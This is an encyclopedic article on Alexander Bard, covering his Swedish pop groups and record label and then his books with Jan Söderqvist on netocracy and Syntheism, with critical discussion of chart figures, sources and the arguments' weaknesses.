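# Alexander Bard: from Swedish pop musician to network-society philosopher

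## The career in outline and the pop music, from 1982 to the 2010s

Alexander Bard (born 17 March 1961 in Medevi, Motala Municipality, Sweden) is a songwriter, record producer, author and lecturer. Pop audiences know him best from Army of Lovers, a Swedish dance-pop group whose single "Crucified" charted across Europe in 1991 and 1992, and from the later groups Vacuum and BWO. Since 2000 he has also written books with the media theorist Jan Söderqvist on how the internet affects power, religion and the self.

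Bard's career began in music, with a first single in 1982. He studied at the Stockholm School of Economics from 1984 to 1989. *Alexander Bard*, a promotional biography from the Lifeboat Foundation, lists his subject as economic geography. In those years he also took up philosophy and social theory, with the stated aim of writing and lecturing on them. He began giving public lectures in 1997, or in 1996 according to the Lifeboat Foundation. His first book with Söderqvist came out in 2000, as did the first album by Alcazar, a disco group he managed and produced. From 2011 he also judged television talent shows.

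Outside Scandinavia, Bard is much less famous than Max Martin, the Swedish writer of hits for American stars. The musicologist Shara Rambarran opens her 2022 essay "Alexander Bard: The 'King Midas' of Scandipop?", published in her online portfolio, with this comparison and calls Bard "a significant music creator to the Scandipop scene". Scandipop is a fan and press word for pop made by Scandinavian writers and producers. The chart record supports "significant" better than "King Midas", since quite a few of the singles failed.

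### How Bard builds a pop act

In spring 2009, with BWO's fourth album out in Sweden and a British single on the way, Bard told the British fan site Scandipop, in *The Alexander Bard Interview!*, that it was boring to write for an established singer who wants a song to renew a career. He preferred to find an unknown singer and develop the act from the start, as he had with Andreas Lundstedt of Alcazar and Martin Rolinski of BWO. Rolinski was not entirely unknown, since he had already competed on the television talent show *Popstars*. BWO had auditioned more than 35 vocalists before meeting him.

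Bard's groups differed mainly in their singer, name and concept, while the people around the singer changed much less. Anders Wollbeck co-wrote and co-produced for Army of Lovers and Vacuum. Anders Hansson worked on Vacuum, Alcazar and BWO, and Henrik Wikström co-wrote for BWO before joining Bard's next group, Gravitonas. Marina Schiptjenko played in both Vacuum and BWO. Fredrik Boklund, who co-directed the video for "Crucified", later directed eight videos for BWO.

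The concept covered both the look and the lyrics. Army of Lovers wore outlandish costumes and sang about crucifixion, and Vacuum set titles such as "Science of the Sacred" and "Pride in My Religion" to symphonic synthpop. Michael Rädel reported in *Army of Lovers*, a German interview from BWO's early years, that Bard worked out the chords first, then the melody and finally the lyrics, though sometimes everything came at once. Bard named ABBA and Kraftwerk as his main influences and said he loved songs that were three and a half minutes long.

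Bard wrote "It's My Life" for the teenage singer Amy Diamond, who already had a career. She sang it in the 2009 Melodifestivalen, the televised contest that chooses Sweden's Eurovision entry. Bard told Scandipop that he met her, talked with her and wrote the song in one day. He thought a ballad would suit her, but she wanted something close to her previous year's entry. He gave way because he believed a songwriter working for someone else should "follow the artist". He considers themes his strength, and he gave her lyrics for a seventeen-year-old, modelled on Robyn's records from the 1990s, to replace a more childlike image.

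Bard said that he took the job only because someone asked, and that he had no other Swedish artist in mind to write for. That was true of his habits in 2009 but less true in the 1980s, when he started out. He then belonged to the songwriting team Norell Oson Bard, with Tim Norell and Ola Håkansson, and worked for several Swedish artists.

In business, Bard prefers small companies and many countries. He told Scandipop that BWO travelled with a small, well-paid crew, and that a worldwide cult following adds up to "a very nice number" of sales. One contract with a Russian label also covered Kazakhstan, Ukraine, Belarus and other countries, so he could deal with 18 territories in a single trip to London. In continental Europe, the German deal had to come first because deals in the other countries followed from it. Britain mattered to him less as a market than as a place that foreign labels watch.

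Bard had a reason to talk down the British chart that spring, since BWO's last two placings there were poor. Even so, the peak positions below support the general point that success at home often did not match success abroad. A dash means the single has no listed placing.

| Single | Sweden | UK | Highest placing elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Crucified" (Army of Lovers, 1991) | 8 | 31 | 1, Belgium (Flanders) |
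| "I Breathe" (Vacuum, 1996) | 2 | – | 4, Italy (airplay) |
| "Crying at the Discoteque" (Alcazar, 2000) | 29 | 13 | 1, Hungary |
| "Living in a Fantasy" (BWO, 2004) | 44 | – | 1, Ukraine |
| "Sunshine in the Rain" (BWO, 2005) | 12 | 69 | 26, Japan |
| "Temple of Love" (BWO, 2006) | 1 | – | – |
| "Lay Your Love on Me" (BWO, 2008) | 2 | 69 | 44, Japan |

### From Baard to Army of Lovers

Bard formed his first act, the synth-punk project Baard, with two striptease dancers, and it released the single "Life in a Goldfish Bowl" in 1982. His next act, Barbie, in which he sang ironic bubblegum pop in women's clothes, had minor success. He abandoned a second Barbie album and in 1987 formed Army of Lovers with two people from Barbie's circle, Jean-Pierre Barda and Camilla Henemark, who performed as La Camilla. The group took its name from a documentary by the German film-maker Rosa von Praunheim.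 The film's title alludes to the Sacred Band of Thebes, a military unit of ancient Greece.

Army of Lovers had a camp style, one of exaggeration and artifice for their own sake. Bard told Rädel that he had wanted to change and redefine camp, and described the group as in some ways the ultimate drag show, with performers who wrote their own songs. Camilla Thulin designed many of the costumes. Bevan Hannah, writing in *The Canberra Times* in 1992, judged from the "Crucified" video that the group had carefully planned its image.

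"Crucified" came out in Sweden in May 1991 on the label Ton Son Ton, as the first single from the second album, *Massive Luxury Overdose*. Bard says he wrote it in under 15 minutes, though he shares the songwriting credit with Wollbeck and Barda. Bard and Wollbeck produced it, and Per Adebratt co-produced and engineered. Barda sang lead, Wollbeck played and programmed the keyboards, and five backing singers from outside the band sang on the choruses. The drum break is a sample of James Brown's "Funky Drummer". Ian Gittins made the record Single of the Week in the British paper *Melody Maker* and highlighted its choruses and ABBA-like harmonies, which owe a good deal to the backing singers.

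The single spent 31 weeks on the Eurochart, a combined chart for the continent, and peaked at number 14 in March 1992. It reached number two in the Netherlands and Greece, number three in Austria and number five in Germany. In Britain it reached 47 on first release and 31 the following February. In the United States it was a club record and reached number six on *Billboard*'s dance chart. "Obsession", the next international hit, spent 32 weeks on the Eurochart but peaked at 29. These figures rule out the claim, sometimes made, that the band had many top 10 hits on the Eurochart.

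Sales are harder to establish. The Lifeboat Foundation biography states that Army of Lovers sold more than seven million records in the 1990s. Other accounts say seven million albums, which is a much larger claim because "records" can include singles. Neither figure is broken down by country or title. The only national figure in circulation is 250,000 copies of *Massive Luxury Overdose* in Germany.

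The line-up changed often, and only Bard and Barda stayed throughout. According to Jason Ankeny's biography of the group, Army of Lovers fired La Camilla after the album's success and replaced her with Michaela de la Cour, a model and schoolteacher. Dominika Peczynski joined in 1992. "Israelism", the first single from the third album, drew accusations that it mocked Jewish culture and then went to number one in Israel. The group released a fourth album, *Glory Glamour and Gold*, in 1994. La Camilla returned for a greatest-hits collection, and Bard ended the group in 1996 to concentrate on Vacuum.

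In the same years Bard wrote and produced with Wollbeck and Adebratt for Midi, Maxi & Efti, a Swedish girl group signed to Columbia Records, but he did not perform in it. The group is known as a cult act, unlike Army of Lovers, which had chart success.

### Stockholm Records

In 1992 Bard and Håkansson founded the label Stockholm Records. Håkansson had become a pop singer in the 1960s, later managed the publishing arm of the Swedish company Sonet, and served as executive producer on "Crucified". The label signed Army of Lovers, the rock band The Cardigans, the dance act E-Type, and Johan Renck, who performed as Stakka Bo and later became a well-known music video director. It also released Vacuum's "I Breathe", so for most of the 1990s Bard was part-owner of the company that released his own music.

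*We must show people that music is for more than just consumption*, Music Business Worldwide's 2017 interview with Håkansson, describes Stockholm Records as a joint venture set up with PolyGram, one of the multinational record groups of the time, to launch Scandinavian artists abroad. This qualifies the Lifeboat Foundation biography's description of the label as Scandinavia's biggest independent record company. The interview article puts the label's sales outside Sweden at 10 million albums and lists The Cardigans, Stakka Bo and the A-Teens, a teenage group that began with ABBA covers, as its successes.

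Accounts of the sale differ. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's biography, Bard sold his shares to Universal Music in 1998, while Music Business Worldwide dates Håkansson's sale to 2001. Both can be right if the founders sold separately, although in another account they sold together in 1998. The buyer is also uncertain, because Music Week (1998) reported that Seagram, Universal's owner, completed its purchase of PolyGram only in December of that year. Bard therefore either sold in the last weeks of 1998 or sold to PolyGram, and the biography used the later owner's name.

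The date Bard left affects how much of the label's success can be credited to him. 45worlds' *Stockholm* lists three Cardigans albums between 1994 and 1998, during his time there, but dates the first A-Teens album to August 1999. If Bard left in 1998, the A-Teens' hits came after his departure. By then, according to the Lifeboat Foundation, he had co-founded area26.com, an incubator that later housed eight companies, including a music management firm and a youth-culture website.

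### Vacuum and Alcazar

Bard formed Vacuum in 1996 with Wollbeck and a newcomer, the singer Mattias Lindblom. Schiptjenko completed the early line-up. Bard and Wollbeck wrote the band's debut single, "I Breathe", and produced it with Hansson and Jacob Schulze. It reached number two in Sweden and was certified gold for 15,000 copies shipped.

According to one account, "I Breathe" topped the Italian singles chart. The only placing that can be traced to a dated chart is number four on the Italian airplay list of the trade paper *Music & Media*, in July 1997. The song could still have reached number one in sales, which the airplay list did not measure.

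Vacuum is also the clearest case of the formula failing to bring repeated success. Despite its collaborators, its concept and a large first hit, the group never had another Swedish top 40 single. Its later records did better in Russia and Ukraine than in most other countries. Bard left after the second album, *Seance at the Chaebol* (1998), while Wollbeck and Lindblom carried on and later also wrote for other artists.

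With Alcazar, formed in 1998, Bard moved behind the scenes. Lundstedt, Tess Merkel and Annika Kjærgaard fronted the group, while Bard managed it and, with Hansson, wrote and produced most of its first album, *Casino*. The group's international hit, "Crying at the Discoteque", takes its music from "Spacer", a 1979 disco single by Sheila and B. Devotion, so the composing credit goes to Nile Rodgers and Bernard Edwards of the American band Chic. Bard, Hansson, Wollbeck and Michael Goulos wrote the new words. Bard and Hansson made the record with a producer credited as Johan S, and Bard has a spoken part in the middle. He told Rädel that he had always defended spoken parts by Europeans on pop records, at a time when only rappers were expected to talk, and that they had worked well for both Alcazar and Army of Lovers.

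Alcazar's "Crying at the Discoteque" charted higher abroad than in Sweden, which shows why Bard cared about export. BMG released it in April 2000 in Sweden, where it peaked at number 29. The company released it elsewhere in Europe in July 2001, in Britain that November and in Australia the following January. It reached number three in Germany, four in Italy, six in Ireland and 13 in Britain. The claim that Alcazar sold 12 million records between 2001 and 2004 circulates without a source. The song's certifications in Germany, Britain, Belgium and Switzerland total 495,000 units, and the British share includes streams counted years later.

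Bard did not write or produce either of Alcazar's two Swedish number ones, "Not a Sinner nor a Saint" (2003) and "Alcastar" (2005), which were both Melodifestivalen entries. Hansson produced the first and co-wrote the second, so some of what looks like Bard's formula may well be Hansson's.

### BWO and Melodifestivalen

Bard and Hansson began work on another group in 2003, with Rolinski as singer and Schiptjenko as the third member. They called it Bodies Without Organs and shortened the name to BWO in early 2006. The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari developed the term "body without organs" in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972). It means, roughly, a body considered apart from the fixed functions that its organs give it. Bard was drawing on Deleuze in his books at the time.

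Bard performed in BWO and co-wrote many of its songs with Hansson, who stayed in the studio as co-producer. Barda co-wrote two songs on the first album. Bard told Rädel that the only reason Barda was not a full member was that he was not a musician, and BWO was a real band that played live. None of the three members worked full time in the band. Schiptjenko was also an art dealer and Rolinski an engineer.

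In Sweden, the group's first album, *Prototype*, reached number two and went platinum. In 2006 both the second album, *Halcyon Days*, and its lead single, "Temple of Love", went to number one. *Prototype* is often credited with seven top 20 singles, and all seven did reach the top 20 of Tracks, a chart run by Swedish public radio. Only two reached the top 20 of the Swedish singles chart, "Sixteen Tons of Hardware" at 11 and "Sunshine in the Rain" at 12.

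Melodifestivalen supplied much of the exposure:

- In 2005 "Gone", which Hansson wrote, finished fifth of eight in its semi-final.
- In 2006 "Temple of Love" came second to the singer Carola.
- In 2008 "Lay Your Love on Me" finished third. Bard and Hansson wrote it with Wikström and Bobby Ljunggren, the two composers of Carola's winning song.
- In 2009 "You're Not Alone" went to the second-chance round and was knocked out there.

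After that last defeat, in a second-chance duel, Bard complained to Scandipop that such duels led people to vote against an act they disliked. He also said that most entrants, BWO included, wanted to reach the Scandinavian television audience and had little interest in winning or going on to Eurovision, and he proposed separating the two contests.

BWO were less successful in Britain. "Sunshine in the Rain" and "Lay Your Love on Me" both peaked at number 69 in 2008, and a third single missed the top 100 that September. Bard blamed a lack of radio play. BBC Radio 2 played the records, but he thought a high placing was close to impossible without Radio 1, which had a younger audience. BWO's British label, Shell Records, was also small, and the first two singles reached numbers one and two on the chart for independent labels. Bard's preference for small companies held the band back in Britain,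 though he did not put it that way.

BWO did better in Japan in 2009, and Bard credited the record company. It spent a year preparing a compilation album and built a campaign around the band's odd image, with a workout video, a "BWO dance" and a "BWO diet". The two singles peaked at 26 and 44, which was respectable for a new foreign act but short of a mass audience. The band stopped working together in early 2010.

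### Gravitonas and the return of Army of Lovers

Bard moved straight to Gravitonas, an electronic rock group with the singer Andreas Öhrn, Wikström on keyboards and production, and the guitarist Ben Smith. Universal Music signed the group to a worldwide deal. Gravitonas refused to make physical records and instead released short EPs for streaming and download, so bloggers and music journalists called it the world's first Spotify band. Bard's public friendship with Daniel Ek, Spotify's founder, reinforced that description.

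Gravitonas's first single, "Kites", spent four months in the top 10 of the Swedish dance chart in 2010. "Religious" entered the Russian chart that November and then reached number 28 on *Billboard*'s club chart. "Everybody Dance", with the Russian singer Roma Kenga, peaked at 18 or 19 in American clubs in 2011, depending on the listing, and "Lucky Star" went to number one in Belarus. The Lifeboat Foundation biography describes the group as "internationally platinum-selling", which seems inconsistent with these results, most of them from club and airplay charts. Bard later left, and by 2015 Öhrn was announcing the group's own record company.

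Army of Lovers, meanwhile, had reunited to record a few new tracks for a compilation around 2001, and again to play in London in 2007 at an evening of Swedish pop that Bard organised. In late 2012 Bard, Barda and Henemark re-formed the group to enter Melodifestivalen with "Rockin' the Ride". The song did not reach the 2013 final, and within days Bard told the press that Henemark was out of the group and Peczynski was back. The group re-recorded the song without Henemark's voice and released "Signed on My Tattoo", a duet with Gravitonas. Its next album of new material, *Sexodus*, appeared in November 2023, 29 years after the previous one.

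## The Futurica Trilogy with Jan Söderqvist

Bard and Söderqvist's first book was *Nätokraterna* (*The Netocrats*, 2000). They completed the Futurica Trilogy with two more books by 2009. The books are about who gains and loses power when the internet replaces print and broadcasting. Bard and Söderqvist expected a new upper class, the netocracy, to displace the owners of capital.

According to the publisher's description of *The Netocrats*, Bard and Söderqvist began working together in the late 1990s. Bard, who had wanted to write philosophy since his student years, was giving a series of lectures at the Stockholm School of Economics, and Söderqvist, a critic, was writing long magazine articles. David de Ugarte, a Spanish writer on networks whom the P2P Foundation's *Netocracy* quotes at length, calls Bard a professor at the school, which probably overstates his role.

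Bard takes from Deleuze the view that a philosopher's job is to construct concepts, and he and Söderqvist coined or redefined many. The best known, "netocracy", is probably not their word. An encyclopedia entry reproduced by the P2P Foundation credits it to the editors of the American technology magazine *Wired* in the early 1990s, who combined "internet" and "aristocracy" to describe an upper class with a technological advantage and a talent for networking. De Ugarte, on the same page, credits the two Swedes. Even if *Wired* used the word first, Bard and Söderqvist changed its meaning by making the netocracy one stage in a historical sequence, with an older ruling class before it and a new underclass beneath it.

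### The argument of *The Netocrats*

The first of the book's eleven chapters is titled "Technology: the motor of historical motion", according to the contents list reproduced in the magazine Neural. Bard and Söderqvist hold that the dominant information technology decides what kind of society people live in, and therefore which abilities are scarce. The people who happen to have those abilities become the elite. On this basis they divide history into feudalism, capitalism and informationalism, their name for the network society. In *Netokrasi, Netokratlar ve Mobilistik Gerçeklikler*, a review of the Turkish edition, Ercan (2015) explains that feudalism took God as its one fixed point and capitalism took Man.

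The printing press, and later the mass media, broke up the feudal order and brought in capitalism. Politicians, academics and entrepreneurs benefited from print and came to run the new society without anyone having to plan it. Bard and Söderqvist write that the bourgeoisie gained power by luck rather than by seizing it, and they expect the netocrats to gain it the same way.

Unlike earlier mass media, the internet carries communication in both directions, so anyone with cheap equipment can publish as well as read. Information then becomes too plentiful to be a source of power in itself, while other people's attention and the ability to pick out what is worth knowing are scarce. According to Marukhovskyi's Ukrainian study of the theory, *Kontseptsiia netokratii* (2005), Bard and Söderqvist expect status to depend on social intelligence, flexibility and how well a person absorbs and processes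 information, and no longer on birth, wealth, sex or skin colour.

Bard and Söderqvist call attention the only currency of the virtual world. They would have preferred to call the new order "attentionalism", but "information society" was already widely used. Sivov (2017), in *Netokratsiyata*, a Bulgarian article on the new class, explains that attention is scarcer than money because it can produce money, while money cannot produce attention. Davydov (2022), in *And The Internet Said, Let Us Make Netocracy in Our Image*, a critical article on Bard and Söderqvist's idea of post-capitalism, lists trust and membership of a virtual "tribe" alongside information and attention as the main resources.

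The netocracy contains three roles, and each takes over from one part of the old elite.

| Role | What the person does | Whom the role replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Curator | Oversees a network, enforces its rules and shows others the way | Politician |
| Nexialist (from Latin *nexus*, a connection) | Acts where networks meet, as a maker of connections | Entrepreneur |
| Eternalist | Interprets the world and supplies the shared outlook | Academic |

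Curators are the most numerous of the three and the most powerful. Formal law cannot keep up with a constantly changing network, so a curator acts as police officer, prosecutor and judge. Curators enforce "netiquette", a professional ethic for life online, and the heavy penalty for breaking it is exclusion from the informational economy. Bard and Söderqvist expect courts and parliaments to lose authority as a result. They rely on competition among curators to stop a few from taking over.

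The consumtariat is the new underclass, below the netocracy. Capitalists needed the proletariat for its labour, but the consumtariat matters because it consumes, and the netocrats regulate that consumption. Its members may well become better off, but a more expensive car or a larger flat will not make them any more powerful.

Reviewers disagree about whether anyone can leave the consumtariat. Ercan reports that its members can earn more by cooperating with netocrats but can never join them. Marukhovskyi quotes passages in which anyone with enough talent and initiative can join, and only capitalists are permanently excluded. The two accounts are consistent if Bard and Söderqvist mean that people can become netocrats through ability but never by earning or paying.

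The result is a pyramid of networks. The bottom level is a network of consumption that anyone can join. Above it, smaller networks of capitalists compete for profit and admit people who have money. The networks at the top admit people with knowledge, useful contacts and the power to attract attention. Alliances at the top are temporary and have no fixed location, so power becomes harder to find and oppose, but no weaker.

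Bard and Söderqvist illustrate how netocrats think with a story about an island. Two netocrats meet in a remote place with impressive ruins, fine beaches and no tourist industry. They could build hotels and an airport and sell the island to the world's tourists, which is ordinary exploitation. Or they could tell only their closest friends, which Bard and Söderqvist coined the word "imploitation" to describe. Netocrats choose imploitation because knowledge that only the members share holds the group together. They may sell valuable information after they have used it, but the capitalist who buys it gets it too late.

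Sivov instead argues that netocrats rise by sharing what they know, which attracts attention, and that withholding information in a network society is as absurd as keeping money in a piggy bank under capitalism. Both accounts can be right if netocrats share information freely inside the network but decline to sell it outside. Sivov adds that hiding information from outsiders is pointless because they could not use it. That may be true of some technical knowledge, but outsiders could presumably use information about a beach.

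### Money against a following

Suppose a woman inherits ten million euros but has no following, while a man with no money writes a newsletter for half a million readers. Both want their city to cancel a new motorway. The heiress can buy advertisements, which people will see for as long as she pays. The writer can put the case to readers who already trust him, ask them to pass it on, and collect donations if he needs money. To reach his readers, she has to win him over first.

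Bard and Söderqvist use "the death of capitalism" to mean that capital now has to seek attention, when it used to be the other way round. The writer belongs near the top of their pyramid and the heiress in the middle, among people whose money gets them into only networks of other wealthy people.

But the heiress could also hire the writer, or buy the company that delivers his newsletter and then raise his fees or close his account. Bard and Söderqvist reply that netocratic power is not worth buying, because buyers lose it as soon as they try to turn it into capital. That is plausible for one newsletter, whose readers may leave when they notice that its author has sold out, but much less plausible for a service that millions of people depend on and cannot easily leave.

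### *The Global Empire*, *The Body Machines* and the translations

According to the publisher's summary of Bard and Söderqvist's *The Futurica Trilogy* (2012), *The Global Empire* covers the netocrats' worldview and how it differs from earlier ideologies, while *The Body Machines* covers what it means to be human in an interactive world. The first volume, *The Netocrats*, already had chapters on both subjects, including one on "the death of man and the birth of the virtual subject", so the trilogy looks more like one argument expanded over three books than three separate theories.

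Ercan and Sivov describe the netocrats' philosophy as "mobilist", meaning that it treats the world as constant movement and gives up trying to explain everything as one fixed whole. Bard and Söderqvist accept that describing this movement requires freezing it for a moment. The virtual subject is a person with several parallel identities. A single, coherent personality, once an ideal, becomes a handicap because it cannot adapt quickly enough. Ercan compares the eternalists to Deleuze's body without organs, the idea that gave BWO its name.

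The publication dates vary slightly between sources. The listing for the one-volume *Futurica Trilogy* dates the Swedish originals to 2000, 2002 and 2009, but some biographies date *The Global Empire* to 2003. Some also date the first English translation to 2003, but the library record for that edition, Bard and Söderqvist's *Netocracy* (2002), shows that Pearson Education published it in 2002. Holderness's *'Netocracy' review in New Scientist* (2002) discussed it that July. Croatian, Russian and Turkish editions followed in 2003, 2004 and 2015, the Croatian one published in Zagreb. Neil Smith translated both *Netocracy* and the 740-page English trilogy of 2012. The publisher Aniara later issued a new e-book of Bard and Söderqvist's *The Netocrats* (2025).

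Encyclopedia entries on Bard put worldwide sales of *The Netocrats* at more than 340,000 copies. They do not break the number down by country or edition, and it is unclear who counted the sales. Biographies also differ on how many languages it has been translated into.

### Reviews and objections

Early reviews were mixed. Holderness thought *Netocracy* much better than its title, which he suspected had helped to sell it to publishers during the dot-com boom. He accepted that netocracies exist, citing the people who represent corporations at conferences and the "non-members" of anarchist groups. But he found the book's view of how people construct truth commonplace, its claim to supersede Marx bold, and some details wrong, including some about copyright. A Croatian archivist's review of the Zagreb edition, *Netokracija. Nova elita moći i život poslije kapitalizma*, reports that critics abroad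 had praised the book for its originality and for bravely crossing the borders between disciplines.

Marukhovskyi was less sure that the book was original. Bard and Söderqvist open by accusing earlier writers on the information society of getting everything essential wrong, yet they cite neither Daniel Bell nor Manuel Castells, two sociologists who built up the field. He also traces their idea of an elite chosen by merit to Michael Young and Peter Drucker, whom they don't acknowledge either. The complaint about credit is fair. De Ugarte, who is far more sympathetic, also derives the general thesis from Castells and the Finnish philosopher Pekka Himanen, but he regards the idea of the new ruling class as Bard and Söderqvist's own. The best defence of the book is therefore that they added a theory of class to a history that others had already written.

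Ercan's most damaging objection is that Bard and Söderqvist neglect production. People still have to make the goods that the consumtariat consumes, and Ercan suggests that this was easy to overlook from Sweden when manufacturing was moving to China. Marukhovskyi also doubts that workers will play only a supporting role in production. Bard and Söderqvist do not deny that production continues, but they argue that it no longer determines who rules. However, factory owners and workers can both stop supplies, a form of power that has no obvious place in the pyramid.

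Ercan also finds no explanation of where the netocrats come from. In some passages they resemble the rebels of 1968, and in others the children of the new right who disapprove of their fathers' excesses. Bard and Söderqvist would have to answer that talent and a new technology can bring a class together before its members share a background. That fits their account of the bourgeoisie, but it makes netocrats hard to identify in advance.

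Sivov objects that the model has totalitarian features and resembles a caste system, since it assumes that whole sections of society are inferior. Bard and Söderqvist admit that the network society is unequal and its power structure ruthless. They can reply that they are describing this society without recommending it, and they also foresee a gradual "netocratisation" of the consumtariat through political struggle and hard work. But the reply is less convincing because they also declare that they wrote the book from beginning to end in the spirit of the netocracy.

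According to Ercan, the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek called the netocracy "cyber-Stalinism" in a 2007 essay. Ercan reports that Žižek accused Bard and Söderqvist of using Marxism's own ideas against it, namely a straight line of historical stages and a conflict between two classes. They could concede the resemblance but reply that they see communication technology, rather than class struggle, as the cause of historical change. They also expect no final, settled society, since the balance of forces within the pyramid keeps shifting. But a reader who doubts that history moves in stages at all has no more reason to accept their version than Marx's.

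### How the forecast has fared

The publisher of the 2012 trilogy claims that events have proved the authors right "in virtually every aspect" and lists Google, Facebook, al-Qaida and WikiLeaks among the things they foresaw. Two of these were not forecasts, since Google became a company and al-Qaida bombed two American embassies in 1998, before the first book came out. The publisher also credits the authors with foreseeing the dot-com crash. According to the South African newspaper the *Mail & Guardian*, they blamed the crash on old-style capitalists who had failed to grasp interactive media. That explanation protects their theory by treating the failure of internet companies as evidence against capitalists rather than against the internet.

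The forecast about attention has proved more accurate. Sivov writes that Bulgarian citizens used social networks to put pressure on politicians during environmental protests between 2008 and 2012, and during the mass protests that brought down the government in 2013. He also argues that a referendum campaign and a pre-election concert by the television host Slavi Trifonov did much to decide the country's presidential election. In these cases, attracting a following gave people political power that they had not bought.

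Sivov's evidence also counts against the stronger claim that money cannot produce attention. He reports that organised trolls and paid-for media had become a normal part of political conflict, and that oligarchic groups were taking over citizens' campaigns for their own ends. People reached this way may be less loyal than a following built over years, but their attention can still affect an election.

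Capital owners have not been displaced. Žižek (2017), in *End of Capitalism, End of Humanity?*, an essay that does not discuss Bard and Söderqvist, argues that Facebook privatised personal contacts, as Google did with search and Amazon with retail, and that the owners of these networks collect a kind of rent from everyone who has to use them. His main example is Bill Gates, who he says became the richest man in the world because Microsoft's software had become an almost universal standard. *The Neofeudalising Tendency of Communicative Capitalism* likens platform owners to feudal lords because they control the tools that other people need for work, charge them for access to the market and collect data on what they do there.

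Bard and Söderqvist could answer that they never expected capitalism to vanish. Marukhovskyi points out that they allow the "capitalist model" to survive as an important component of a higher information system, though he thinks this contradicts what they say about capitalism's death. They could also answer that Gates and the founders of Facebook and Google are netocrats, who understood networks before the old companies did and took the profits as well. Bard and Söderqvist do predict that netocrats will end up with the money.

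This second answer saves the theory but weakens it, because these founders also owned large stakes in their companies. If a major shareholder can be a netocrat, then owning capital is compatible with ruling the network, and little is left of the claim that capitalists can never enter the netocracy. Popular users of a platform have plenty of attention but little say over its rules. Elon Musk already had one of the largest followings on Twitter, but he still had to buy the company in 2022 to take control of it.

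## The later books: Syntheism, Digital Libido, and Process and Event

After three books on power in the network society, Bard and Söderqvist turned to what people in that society can believe in and live by, in *Syntheism* (2014), *Digital Libido* (2018) and *Process and Event* (2023). The subjects are connected because, in their history, each kind of society needs a belief to hold it together. In the South China Morning Post's *Syntheism founder Alexander Bard paves the way for a new elite*, published the week *Syntheism* came out, Bard said that Christianity had kept people on the land under feudalism and individualism had kept them consuming under capitalism. He said Syntheism would keep them online, and that he was one of its storytellers. This account makes belief sound like a tool of whoever is in charge, which is odd coming from the founder of a religion.

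The three later books form a second trilogy. It is called the "Grand Narrative Trilogy" in the notes to *Currents 065*, a Jim Rutt Show podcast episode with Bard, and the "Narratology trilogy" on the website of Bard's speaker agency. Narratology is Bard's word for the study of the stories people tell to make sense of their lives.

### *Syntheism*: a god that people make

Bard and Söderqvist start from the claim that nobody has ever lived without gods. In *The syntheological pyramid*, the fifth chapter of *Syntheism*, they write that people produce gods whenever they put one thing ahead of another. A newborn reaching for the breast already does this, so the breast is, in their account, everyone's first god. That leaves the question of which god people can still find credible after science and philosophy have disposed of the one who created the world.

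Their answer is a god that people create. They call it Syntheos and define it as a community's shared future utopia. They regard the internet as an incarnation of Syntheos, because people made it and it then began to change how they live. The P2P Foundation's *Alexander Bard on Syntheism the Creation of God in the Internet Age*, a description of Bard's talk with the podcaster Brendan Graham Dempsey, describes this as a networked event towards which everyone is heading.

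The opening claim is true only because its definition of a god is so wide. If preferring tea to coffee is enough to produce a god, then atheists have gods too, but not the kind whose existence they deny. Bard and Söderqvist partly accept this, describing their gods as deliberate inventions and useful metaphors that they don't expect anyone to find in space. They have four gods, each with a festival.

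| God | What it stands for | Whose god it is | Festival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheos | The void, or what is possible | Hegel | Midwinter |
| Pantheos | The universe, or what exists | Spinoza | Midsummer |
| Entheos | Difference, time and ecstasy | Nietzsche and Deleuze, among others | Spring equinox, the syntheist new year |
| Syntheos | The community and its utopia | The syntheists | Autumn equinox |

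Bard and Söderqvist trace this scheme to Zoroaster, the ancient Iranian prophet, and his hymns, the Gathas. They interpret the name of his god, Ahura Mazda, as a union of being (Ahura) and mind (Mazda), and argue that Zoroaster ranked mind, the god that people create, above being. Scholars usually translate the name as "Wise Lord", which gives this reading little support.

A more serious difficulty is that Bard and Söderqvist find the divine in having a utopia at all, whatever its content, so they have no religious reason to prefer a humane utopia to a murderous one. Bard is aware of the danger. According to the P2P Foundation, he expects a new order called "sensocracy", which could turn out either pluralist or totalitarian.

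### Relations before individuals

In the sixth chapter, *Irreducible multiplicity*, Bard and Söderqvist argue that relations come before things. They distinguish this view, relationalism, from relativism, which holds that separate objects exist and only their positions depend on one another. They think there are no separate objects, even at the smallest scale, so an object is a pattern of relations that an observer has frozen for a moment. They likewise see a person as a "dividual", Deleuze's term for a self with several identities, like the virtual subject of the trilogy.

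Bard and Söderqvist take most of this from two thinkers. The British philosopher Alfred North Whitehead argued in *Process and Reality* (1929) that the world consists of events rather than lasting things. Bard and Söderqvist call his work "the syntheist manifesto par excellence". Like him, they keep the word "God" as a name for the creativity in every event. They also adopt the Danish physicist Niels Bohr's view that quantum uncertainty is a feature of the world itself, not a result of the limits of measurement.

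The chapters are inconsistent about the connection between Bohr and Whitehead. In one, the two men influence each other, and in another, Bohr finds inspiration in Whitehead. In a third, Whitehead develops his philosophy completely independently of the quantum revolution.

The use of physics is the weakest part of the book. Bard and Söderqvist write that Bohr proved the universe to be indeterministic and that contemporary physics gives their metaphysics a solid foundation. But Bohr offered an interpretation of quantum mechanics, not a proof, and the physicist David Bohm later produced a deterministic interpretation that makes the same predictions. Even if Bohr was right about particles, his conclusion may not apply to people. Bard and Söderqvist draw on the French philosopher Bruno Latour to argue that society must follow the same pattern as the quantum world because it rests on that world.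 But a whole often has different properties from its parts. Water is wet, for example, although a single molecule of it is not. People may well depend on one another as deeply as Bard and Söderqvist believe, but the evidence would have to come from studying people.

*A Newer New Age*, an independent thesis on the book from the University of Gothenburg, identifies three ways Bard and Söderqvist try to make Syntheism credible. They claim a long tradition of philosophers of change, they appeal to quantum physics for confirmation, and they offer direct experience through psychedelic drugs, which are supposed to dissolve the self into an "infinite now". The thesis also finds irony in a religion whose gods are both real principles of the universe and mere projections. It interprets this irony as a way to keep the meaning religion provides without the embarrassment of believing something false.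 The thesis's title challenges Bard and Söderqvist's insistence that Syntheism is not New Age.

### The movement

Accounts of the movement's origin differ. The South China Morning Post reports that Bard founded the religion two years before the book, after a revelation at Burning Man, the annual festival in the Nevada desert. Bard and Söderqvist write that members of a syntheist online forum agreed on the names of the four gods and that no single person invented them. Both accounts can be true, since Bard could have started the movement and its members could then have chosen the names.

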